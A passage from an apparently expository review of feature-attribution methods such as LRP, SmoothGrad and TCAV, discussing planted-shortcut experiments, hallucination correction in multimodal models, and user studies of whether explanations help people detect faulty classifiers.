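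All the models in the study have at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for three of the four benchmarks. When they switched it back on for 21 instruction-following cases, 16 kept the same classification. This is mildly reassuring for short tasks, but it is weaker evidence about large models that reason at length before they answer, where the first error may occur thousands of tokens before anyone notices it. LRP also requires access to a model's weights, so people who only use a commercial model through its interface can't run this analysis.

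### Using relevance to change the output

A diagnosis can be tested more strictly by using it to correct the error. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the neurons in the language model Phi-1.5 by relevance and altered individual ones. One neuron in layer 17 responded to text about cold places and raised the scores of words such as "freezing" and "Arctic". The researchers changed the output "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching off this neuron and activating others. This demonstrates some control over which word the model produces, but the original output wasn't an error. Arras and colleagues suggest that relevance could also guide pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network, but they tested it only on input tokens.

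Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used relevance to correct errors in models that answer questions about images or sound and sometimes describe things that aren't there. Using AttnLRP, they found that text tokens received most of the relevance, and that the imbalance tended to be greatest when the answer was wrong.

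Their method adjusts the model while it answers. Before each new token, the program makes small changes $\Delta$ to the keys and values in the attention layers, in order to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P}\log\frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\Delta \,\|\, p)$$

where $P$ is the set of image or sound tokens, $k$ runs over all the input tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the formula favours high scores. The first term is small when the image or sound has a large share of the relevance. The second penalises changes to the model's predicted probabilities $p$, with a strength of $\lambda$. The program discards the changes after each token, so the model's weights stay as they were. Allouche and Keshet call this LIME, but it has no connection with the older method of that name.

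The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 79.8 to 87.9 percent on questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The gain was much smaller for the newer Qwen2.5-VL, from 85.3 to 86.4 percent. When LLaVA-1.5 described photographs freely, the share of captions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52 to 42.7 percent. It also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there (72 percent, down from 75.2), so some of the improvement may come from saying less. Qwen2-Audio improved from 56.2 to 63.4 percent on the easiest set of questions about sounds.

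To test whether relevance was responsible, the researchers changed only which tokens the procedure favoured. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 on questions about objects that were in the picture.

| Change in relevance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24 |
| Towards random tokens | 83.35 |
| Towards all image tokens | 90.44 |
| Towards the part of the image with the object | 92.12 |
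| Away from all image tokens | 82.65 |
| Away from the part with the object | 79.82 |

This is better evidence than most heatmap studies offer, because the researchers changed the relevance in both directions and measured the answers separately. However, the right answer to every question in this experiment was yes, so a change that made the model answer yes more often would also have raised its accuracy. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the model also improved on the full benchmark, which includes questions about objects that aren't in the picture. Every row uses LRP, so it's unclear from the table whether a simpler score such as gradient times input would have worked as well.

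The correction also made LLaVA-1.5 run 9.4 times more slowly with seven rounds of adjustment per token. The model scored 90.3 percent on the easiest set of questions about photographs. With MemVR, a method that modifies hidden states without calculating relevance, it scored 88.5 percent on the same questions and ran only 4 percent more slowly.

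## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

Researchers can find out how often attribution methods miss a fault by planting one. They add a cue, such as a hospital's tag, to the training pictures of one class and train a model on the result. They train a second model on pictures where the cue is absent or equally common in every class, and compare the two models' heatmaps. If a method is useful for finding shortcuts, the heatmaps should differ in a way that points to the cue.

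The comparison works only if the first model really relies on the cue and the second doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked this with a spurious score:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture without the cue, $x + c$ is the same picture with the cue added, $f$ gives the model's answer, and $j$ is the class that went with the cue in training. If a model labels 1,000 untagged photographs "cargo ship", and adding an agency's tag changes 900 of those answers to "ferry", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every cue they used. They did not use models in between, which may well be the usual case in practice.

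### Tags, stripes and blur

The pictures were X-rays of children's hands showing bone development, X-rays of knees with different grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers planted one of three cues: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not LRP.

Their measures compare pairs of heatmaps using the structural similarity index:

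| Measure | One heatmap | The other heatmap | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Shortcut model, picture with cue | Ideal heatmap that marks only the cue | The method finds the cue |
| Unknown cue | Shortcut model, picture without cue | Normal model, same picture | Nothing looks wrong |
| False alarm | Normal model, picture with cue | Shortcut model, same picture | The normal model seems to use the cue |

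A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one. This variant is the most informative for debugging, because it puts both models on the same scale. These are the results for the tag:

| Pictures | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
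| Knees | Shortcut | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Shortcut | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high. By that standard, most of the methods mark a visible tag when the model relies on it and the tester has a picture that contains it. But they mark the tag almost as strongly when the model ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps of the normal model were closer to the ideal than those of the shortcut model. Guided backpropagation did best at finding the tag, but it also gave the highest values for normal models. Results for the stripes were similar.

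All four methods did badly on the blur, with similarities to the ideal heatmap between 0.13 and 0.35 on all three kinds of picture. This isn't surprising, because a blurred background covers most of the picture and has no outline. An operator also couldn't tell whether the blur or, say, the brightness mattered, even from a heatmap that correctly marked the background. The exact figures are uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, with no explanation of the difference.

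The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. On pictures without a tag, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, where it was 0.64 to 0.75. The researchers conclude that the methods give no sign of a cue the tester doesn't know about. But on their own scale, most of these values count as weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. The results don't include the similarity between two normal models. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, so two normal networks with different starting weights might also score about 0.4. The conclusion is probably right anyway, because an operator who has one model and only untagged X-rays sees some bright patches over bones and has nothing to compare them with.

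The similarity index is an unreliable basis for any of these measures. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the known-cue measure to artificial heatmaps for pictures of simple shapes. A perfect heatmap scored 1.000, and one made of random noise scored 0.965. Real heatmaps on a similar task scored 0.73 to 0.88, lower than the noise. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues had found that two random images score below 0.00023. The constants in the index may explain the discrepancy, because the index approaches 1 for any two heatmaps whose values are tiny compared with those constants.

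Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation vectors (TCAV) and influence functions. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the tester asked about them specifically. They also had a radiologist mark the joints and bones that doctors use to judge a child's age. TCAV scores for these legitimate concepts didn't differ significantly between normal and shortcut models, so a tester who asked only about anatomy would have learned nothing about the tag. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Influence functions ranked more tagged training pictures near the top for the shortcut model, but only when the tester started from a tagged picture. The shortcut models did better than the normal ones on a common check of such rankings, whether the top training pictures belong to the right class, so the check would have made them look more trustworthy.

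Software can cut pictures into segments and treat each segment as a candidate concept, so that nobody has to name the concepts in advance. When the researchers tried this, the software isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples, and the method didn't work for the stripes or the blur. None of these results involves human judgement, which the same paper examined separately in a study with 200 people.

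### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues set out to measure how much of a watermark's importance in heatmaps comes from its being conspicuous. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the linked version, a pale, translucent logo with lettering appeared on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights per split.

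The networks learned the shortcut. The table shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. A model that guesses gets 0.5.

| Training pictures | Tested on linked | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
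| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The linked model scores best on data like its training data, but its score falls to 0.79 when the watermark no longer correlates with the class. The balanced model performs about equally well on all the data.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with a watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps for both. They measured the average size of the scores on the watermark's pixels, compared with the average over the whole picture:

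$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |\phi_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |\phi_i|}$$

$W$ is the set of 1,983 watermark pixels and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture, 16,384. A ratio of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice as much importance as an average pixel. For comparison, the researchers computed the same ratio for a simple edge detector, which doesn't use a model at all. These are the average ratios for cat pictures:

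| Method | Linked model, watermark | Balanced model, watermark | Model trained without watermarks, watermark | Linked model, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (a precursor of guided backpropagation) | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP (Shapley values estimated from gradients) | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
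| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |

All the methods assigned extra importance to the watermark, whichever model they explained. The ratio was highest for models trained without watermarks, which couldn't have learned to associate them with dogs. Across all three kinds of model, the presence of a watermark explained between 45 percent (deconvolution) and 67 percent (LRP with the epsilon rule) of the variation in the ratio. Whether training was linked or balanced explained 2 or 3 percent. Watermarks in random positions gave similar results.

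The 3 percent figure for LRP understates how much the heatmaps differed, because it pools pictures with and without watermarks, and the two models' heatmaps barely differ on those without. For the alpha-beta rule on watermarked cats, the average ratios were 2.11 and 1.77, and the reported standard errors imply a spread between pictures of about 0.35. The gap is therefore about one standard deviation, so the type of training explains roughly a fifth of the variation among these pictures. The researchers first averaged each picture's ratio over five networks, so single networks would vary more. Someone who had both models could probably tell them apart from a few dozen heatmaps, but an operator usually has no balanced model for comparison. A ratio of 2.11 is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that has learned nothing about watermarks gives 3.18.

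That 3.18 isn't necessarily an LRP error. The models trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared in the test pictures (0.871 on balanced data, against 0.898), so the watermark probably disturbed their outputs, and a faithful heatmap should show that. Clark and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the watermark's role in training, not with its effect on each model's output, so the experiment is stronger evidence that bright patches don't identify shortcuts than that the methods are unfaithful. A balanced model might also use a watermark as a suppressor variable, but its ratio should then be higher than that of a model trained without watermarks, and it was lower.

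Another part of the experiment is more damaging to the claim of faithfulness. The researchers reversed the coding of brightness, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But the epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients also reversed for the linked and balanced models. The alpha-beta rule and deconvolution still gave the watermark extra importance. The reversal makes sense for methods that multiply by the input, or by its difference from a baseline of zero, because a pale watermark has large pixel values under one coding and small ones under the other. Whether an operator finds a shortcut could therefore depend on how a programmer chose to code brightness.

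Clark and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the lightness of whole pictures. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when they removed the link between lightness and class. Yet every attribution method except deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness values in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

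### Objections to the watermark experiment

The most important objection is that the ratio uses absolute values, which discard the sign of the relevance. In a model that takes the watermark as a sign of a dog, the watermark should have positive relevance for "dog" and negative relevance for "cat", while in a balanced model its effect should have no consistent direction. Clark and colleagues used absolute values because they wanted to measure importance in general. Comparing signed scores for each class might separate the models much better, but they didn't do this. They also tested only small networks with standard settings for each method, and they acknowledge that the cats and dogs themselves may have received at least as much importance as the watermark. They reply that an operator would still see a watermark with twice the average importance and draw conclusions from it, which seems right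 for an operator who looks at ordinary heatmaps.

The experiment also doesn't refute the best-known LRP finding, the tag on the horse photographs, because edited pictures had confirmed that shortcut. The tag's conspicuousness also can't easily explain why heatmaps for the older classifier marked the tag while those for the neural network marked the horse and rider. The watermark results do suggest that the highlighted tag would have been weak evidence of a shortcut without the edited pictures.

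Tan and colleagues (2025), studying what they call explanatory inversion, trained a network to recognise shapes and then added a bright pixel to the top left corner of test pictures from one class. The training pictures didn't have the pixel, so the network couldn't have learned to associate it with the class. Several of the four methods they tested (integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley values and LIME) still shifted importance to the pixel. They take this as a failure of the explanations and assume that the pixel leaves the model's decision unchanged. But a network can respond to a pixel without having learned anything about it. Occlusion gives a feature a nonzero score only if the output changes when the feature is removed, so such a score for the pixel would be correct. As with the watermarks, the heatmap may accurately show an effect that has nothing to do with a shortcut.

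### More favourable results

Cardozo and colleagues asked whether heatmaps contain any information about a shortcut, visible or not. They used pictures of simple two-dimensional shapes and of three-dimensional objects, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the cue. For each cue they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from one explanation which kind of model produced it. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind for training and from the other 30 of each kind for testing. The score is the classifier's test accuracy, and 50 percent is chance.

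| Pictures | Cue | Integrated gradients | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| 2D shapes | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| 2D shapes | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D objects | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D objects | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D objects | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

So the heatmaps differed systematically between the two kinds of model, even for noise spread over the whole picture. On the three-dimensional objects, the classifier was at least 98 percent accurate even on pictures that didn't contain the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

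This contradicts the idea that heatmaps depend only on the picture, but it is not yet a method for finding unknown shortcuts. The researchers trained a new classifier for each cue using models they already knew to be faulty, whereas an operator doesn't have 70 models with the same unknown fault. The experiment also doesn't show that the classifier used signs of the cue. Training on altered pictures might change the overall strength or texture of a network's gradients, and the classifier could detect that change without any information about where the cue was. To test whether the approach could help in practice, researchers would need to train the classifier on models with some cues and test it on models with others.

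Planted sounds are another favourable case. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added a cough at a random point to every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. The AUROC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which shows that the network used the coughs. To explain a decision, the researchers divided a recording into pieces a tenth of a second long and ran the network on about 3,000 copies with different pieces masked. They fitted a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the network's score from the pattern of masking. The explanation consisted of the pieces that contributed most to the forest's predictions. The method resembles LIME, but a random forest can capture interactions between pieces, and it did better than the linear version in their tests.

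The explanations located the coughs with an AUROC of 0.92, where 1 would mean that every piece with a cough ranked above every piece without one. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. They might, since the developer could play back the most important piece and hear a cough. But the paper doesn't report how well explanations of the original network, which wasn't trained to associate coughs with happiness, located the same coughs. In the one recording shown for both networks, the original network's explanation mainly marks the word "great" but also gives some importance to the cough. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that the network had few coughs in its training data and that the sound affected its scores. This is the same kind of false alarm that appeared with tags and watermarks, though apparently milder.

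The same researchers found that a standard faithfulness test was a poor guide to which method located sounds best. In a task where a network counted drum kicks, the test ranked KernelSHAP first, but KernelSHAP came last when they compared the explanations with the actual times of the kicks.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, tried to make patterns visible across many pictures. Their method, Segment Attribution Tables, uses image-recognition software to divide each picture into named parts, such as "mane" or "watermark", and averages the heatmap within each part:

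$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{|M_k|}\sum_{i \in M_k} \phi_i$$

$M_k$ is the set of pixels in part $k$. The program takes the absolute value only after averaging, so positive and negative scores in the same part cancel and noisy areas rank lower. It then combines the results for all pictures that contain a part with the same name. A watermark therefore stays in one row of the table wherever it appears in the picture, whereas SpRAy might split it between groups.

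Hinns and Martens tested this on pictures of horses and zebras, with watermarks in random corners of the zebra pictures. The average score was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. An operator would notice at once that the watermark scored highest, but the cat and dog experiment is a reason to also check the scores for a model trained on pictures whose watermarks had no link to the class.

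Hinns and Martens made such a comparison with photographs of people in action. The training pictures showed climbers on rock walls and divers under water. One network learned from these pictures alone, and another also learned from pictures in other settings. The second network's heatmaps gave more importance to the person and generally less to the rock, water or sea. Some of the second network's training pictures had also been cropped and flipped, so the difference can't be due entirely to the change of settings. Still, the heatmaps differed in the expected direction for all three actions shown.

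A cue can appear in the table only if the segmentation software detects it. For some of their tests on ordinary photographs, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve parts typical of each class and then edited the lists. Such a list is unlikely to include a cue nobody has thought of. The software can also segment images without a list, but Adebayo and colleagues had trouble isolating even a hospital tag, which suggests that this won't always work.

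### Cues missing from the picture

A shortcut can also cause an error when the cue is absent. If a model has learned that horses come with tags, it may reject an untagged horse because the tag is missing. An ordinary heatmap can hardly show this. In the small horse-and-tag network, LRP's basic rule, occlusion, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero all give a missing tag a score of 0, because there is no tag to attribute the output to. The plain gradient gives it 1, which correctly shows that a tag would raise the output. But in a real picture the missing tag is a pattern of many pixels, and the gradients at those pixels don't form a recognisable tag.

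In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures in a network's training data but left the test pictures unchanged. The network often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which would suggest to an operator that the network was relying on the right part of the picture and had merely misclassified the animal.

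Their solution is to explain the training pictures instead. They first measure how closely each training picture $z$ is related to the test picture $z_{\text{test}}$, by comparing the directions in which the two would move the network's weights:

$$S(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta),\; \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)\big)$$

A positive value means that a small training step on $z$ would reduce the error on the test picture, and a negative value means that it would increase it. Influence functions ask a similar question, but Bacha and George found that those tended to pick out unusual training pictures whose relevance was hard to see. The second step is to calculate how $S$ would change with each pixel of the training picture:

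$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial S(z, z_{\text{test}})}{\partial z_i}$$

The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the training picture connect it to the test picture. The researchers average the heatmap over noisy copies, as in SmoothGrad. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with red squares, and the heatmap the researchers present is bright over the square.

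To check that these heatmaps mark the pixels that matter, the researchers took a network trained on small photographs and gave it one more training step on a picture with some of its pixels removed. Keeping the 10 percent of pixels with the highest scores reduced the error on the related test picture by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10 percent. Keeping the top pixels worked significantly better than keeping random ones until the researchers kept 70 percent or more of the picture. So the scores carry information about what the network learns from a picture, at least over a single step.

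The evidence on shortcuts is thinner. In a larger test, Bacha and George added a coloured square to between 0 and 100 percent of the dog pictures in a training set, and then to ships in the test set. As the share of dogs with squares grew, the network mistook more of these ships for dogs, and a larger part of the top scores fell inside the square. Some of that increase is expected because more of the training pictures contained a square. The test used only five ships at each step. Because the ships had squares, it doesn't cover the case of a missing cue, for which the sheep is the main evidence.

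Even so, this approach addresses a gap in ordinary heatmaps. It requires the training data, which people who buy a finished model often don't have, and a known error to start from. An operator who has found untagged sheep that the model gets wrong already has some shifted data and knows there is a problem, and the method can then help find the cause.

### Are planted cues like natural ones?

The planted cues in most of these experiments are probably easier to find than natural ones. A tag, stripe or red square has sharp edges, sits apart from the object, and is the only fault the researchers put there. Adebayo and colleagues also kept only models that followed the cue at least 85 percent of the time. Natural shortcuts can be weaker and less distinct, like the smooth bands of sky around aeroplanes, or hard to separate from legitimate evidence, like the outline of a brain in an Alzheimer's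 scan. Clark and colleagues warn that benchmarks with conspicuous cues, such as artificial lesions in medical images, may make methods that simply mark whatever stands out look better than they are. If so, the failures with blur may be a better guide to performance on real hospital data than the successes with tags. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner, which may not leave a visible mark on the image.

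In other ways the experiments are harder than a real audit. In the unknown-cue measure, the tester doesn't know about the cue and has no pictures that contain it. Real testers who don't know about a cue usually do have pictures that contain it, because developers normally take test pictures from the same collection as the training pictures, but they still have to notice it. An auditor can also look at thousands of heatmaps together, whereas most of these measures score each heatmap separately. The horse tag, for example, kept appearing in the same corner, and its words made clear that it had nothing to do with horses.

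An auditor can also test a model by editing the images. In the watermark experiment, removing the watermark from the dog images and adding it to the cat images would have distinguished the linked model from the balanced one without any heatmap, as the spurious score does for tags. A heatmap that marks every conspicuous object might still suggest which edits to try, provided it marks only a few things and the cue is one of them. It would not have marked the planted blur, and the experiments rarely report how many other highlighted regions an auditor would have had to test before finding the cue.

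## Studies of people who use the explanations

Attribution methods have at least two kinds of users. Developers and auditors use explanations to decide whether a model is fit for release, while end users, such as doctors reading scans, use them to decide whether to accept a particular answer. An explanation can help with one of these decisions but not the other. For example, if an explanation highlights a hospital tag on an X-ray, that may be reason enough for a developer to hold the model back, but it doesn't help a doctor judge whether the patient has pneumonia.

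### Deciding whether to release a model

Adebayo and colleagues tested the developer's decision in a study with 200 people, alongside their computed measures. Participants assessed models that classify dog breeds, some sound and some reliant on a planted cue. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The researchers randomly chose one group to be warned about possible spurious cues and told the other, "blinded" group nothing about them. Participants saw the models' predictions either alone or with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or a ranking of training pictures by influence functions. These are the median ratings:

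| Explanation | Blinded, sound model | Blinded, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Blinded participants did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the methods. Among the participants who had been warned, only those who used TCAV conclusively rejected them.

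This is a poor result for a tool that is supposed to reveal unsuspected faults, but the ratings do show some benefit. Without an explanation, blinded participants rated the faulty models as highly as the sound ones. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating for the faulty models was one point lower, at 3, the middle of the scale. These participants were therefore undecided about models that they should have rejected. An undecided developer might investigate further, or might release the model because nothing looked clearly wrong.

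The advantage of TCAV over SmoothGrad is also less clear than "only TCAV worked" suggests. With either method, warned participants rated the faulty models one point below the sound ones. Ratings with TCAV were lower for both kinds of model, with a median of 2 for the faulty ones. The medians are also too coarse for a one-point difference to mean much. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the faulty models higher than the sound ones, 4 to 3, for no obvious reason except chance. The median rating with influence functions was 3 in every condition, so they gave participants no apparent help in telling the models apart.

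Some of this failure is due to the methods, because people can't extract information that a heatmap doesn't contain. On the dog photographs, SmoothGrad heatmaps had marked the planted tag nearly as strongly for the sound model as for the faulty one, so it was reasonable for a participant who saw a bright tag to stay undecided. TCAV had raised fewer false alarms in the computed tests, but it requires someone to name the cue, which may be why it worked best for people who had been warned.

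The participants included 30 machine learning researchers and 21 practitioners. Another 50 described themselves as very familiar with the subject, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. About half had trained a model before. A study limited to people who debug models professionally might have had better results, although experience wouldn't make the two kinds of SmoothGrad heatmap easier to distinguish.

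A more important limitation is that the control group saw only predictions. Participants couldn't add a tag to a picture and run the model again, which is how the researchers themselves confirmed that a model was faulty. Because the study compares explanations only with having almost no tools, it doesn't show whether a developer with an hour to spend should use it on heatmaps or on edited pictures.

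### Why demonstrations succeed and user studies fail

These results seem to conflict with the published cases in which heatmaps exposed a shortcut. One of the best known comes from LIME's inventors, who demonstrated the method in 2016 on a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Adebayo and colleagues explain the conflict by arguing that explanations have mostly revealed cues the researchers already knew about or suspected, and have done badly when people had to find an unexpected one.

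The same team's earlier work fits this account. In a 2020 debugging study, whose design they reused in the later one, Adebayo, Muelly and two others found that attribution methods could identify a spurious cue in the training data. But that cue was known in advance, and Adebayo and colleagues now cite the study as evidence that end users struggle to diagnose a model's errors with such methods.

Prior knowledge can't explain how Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag in the horse pictures, because they didn't know about it before they saw the heatmaps. But they were experts in the method and looked at many pictures, and the tag was easy to recognise. Participants in an experiment usually have none of these advantages. The discovery is compatible with the experimental results if heatmaps can occasionally lead a persistent expert to a conspicuous cue but don't reliably lead an ordinary user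 to one.

Another experiment that Adebayo and colleagues cite suggests that people would struggle to find errors even with perfectly faithful scores. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) asked people to find the mistakes of linear models that predict house prices. Participants could see the coefficients, which describe a linear model completely, but they still found the models hard to debug. If people struggle even then, better attribution formulas alone won't solve the problem, because people also have to know what the correct rule looks like and notice where the model departs from it.

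### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers can test whether someone understands a model by asking them to predict its output on new pictures. A person who has worked out that snow makes a classifier output "wolf" should predict "wolf" for a husky in the snow. This measures understanding without relying on people's own reports of it.

A test of whether people understand a model needs pictures on which the suspected rule and the intended rule give different answers. The invented model described earlier answers "ferry" whenever an agency's name appears in the photograph. Someone who wrongly believes that it recognises ships will always expect it to give the correct class. On the original held-out photographs, this person will predict the model's answer 95 percent of the time, because that is how often the model is correct. On photographs where half of each class has the name, the same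 person will be right only 50 percent of the time, while someone who has noticed the shortcut will always be right.

At least one user study, by Alqaraawi and colleagues in 2020, has tested LRP. According to a summary by Adebayo and colleagues, the LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them only limited help in predicting its output on new pictures. This modest result is discouraging for debugging, because developers need to predict a model's behaviour on new pictures to anticipate its failures.

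Simpler aids may help people as much as attribution heatmaps do. In a large user study on image tasks, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found heatmaps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. Retrieving similar images requires no theory of how to divide a score among pixels, so it is a natural baseline for claims that heatmaps help. Many evaluations instead compare heatmaps with giving people no explanation.

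*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that develops several attribution methods, describes a similar limit. Fel and his colleagues tested attribution methods with real users and were surprised to find them of little use for understanding models. Heatmaps were enough for people to identify biases in simple settings, but were ineffective in complex ones.

Fel considers two explanations. One is that the models reason too differently from people for even a perfect heatmap to be easy to interpret, and the remedy would be to train models to use the same features as people. The other is that heatmaps show which part of an image a model relies on but not which features of that part, and the remedy would be to explain models in terms of concepts. The second explanation accounts well for the split between simple and complex cases. If a heatmap for a wolf marks the snow, the viewer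 can almost identify the cue from its location, because there is little else in that part of the picture. If a heatmap marks a bird's head, the viewer can't tell which feature of the head mattered.

So people do best with heatmaps when the cue, like the horse tag, is in a separate part of the picture and is clearly irrelevant to the task.

### Marking concepts for removal

People may find faults more easily when software presents a model's features one at a time. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested this in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, using networks that first score an input for a set of concepts and then calculate the answer from those scores alone. The explanation is part of such a network's calculation, so there is less doubt that it is faithful.

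Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts that seemed spurious in two kinds of network, for two tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds, and cats from dogs. PIP-Net learns visual concepts, and the students saw the ten image patches that most strongly activated each one. Post-hoc CBM uses named concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "harbor", and the students saw only the names. The researchers deleted the marked concepts, then retrained the network with a method designed to stop it relying on them. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the students' sessions.

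| Network and task | Agreement between students | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 97.9% | 71.9 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 82.4% | 52.4 | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 51.4% | 25.8 | 13.9 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | 44.8% | 84.5 | 73.9 | 89.3 |

The students agreed closely about concepts shown as images, but much less about those given only as names. One likely reason is that they could easily see that a patch of bamboo behind a bird was background, but with only a name they had to guess what in the photograph had triggered the concept. Enouen and Galhotra point out that the retraining worked across users despite this disagreement.

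Marking the right concepts didn't always improve the model. When the researchers deleted the marked concepts from Post-hoc CBM without retraining it, worst-group accuracy on the birds fell by almost half. That network used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and Enouen and Galhotra suspect that it relied on the background at the expense of useful features. Results for this condition also varied widely between sessions (the standard deviation was about 16 points), so the averages for Post-hoc CBM are rough.

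The users' task in this experiment was easier than a real search for unknown faults would be. The instructions explained shortcuts, gave the example of wolves and snow, and told the students to mark concepts that weren't on the right object. The researchers had also added potentially spurious names to the list. The students were thus in much the same position as the warned group in the blinded study, and their task was easier because they only had to answer yes or no for each concept.

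Marking the named concepts may not have needed people. Enouen and Galhotra gave the same job to GPT-3.5, an older language model, which marked more concepts than the students did. After retraining with its choices, worst-group accuracy was 58.3 percent on the birds and 87.5 percent on the cats and dogs, close to the results with the students' choices. A language model can apparently tell from the name alone that a harbour isn't part of a bird. It is harder to get the cue a network actually uses onto a list in a form that a person or program can recognise.

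### Accepting or rejecting a single answer

Doctors who use a finished model usually can't change it, but they need to know when to overrule it. Heatmaps are the most common kind of explanation in medical imaging, according to *Fool Me Once?* (2024).

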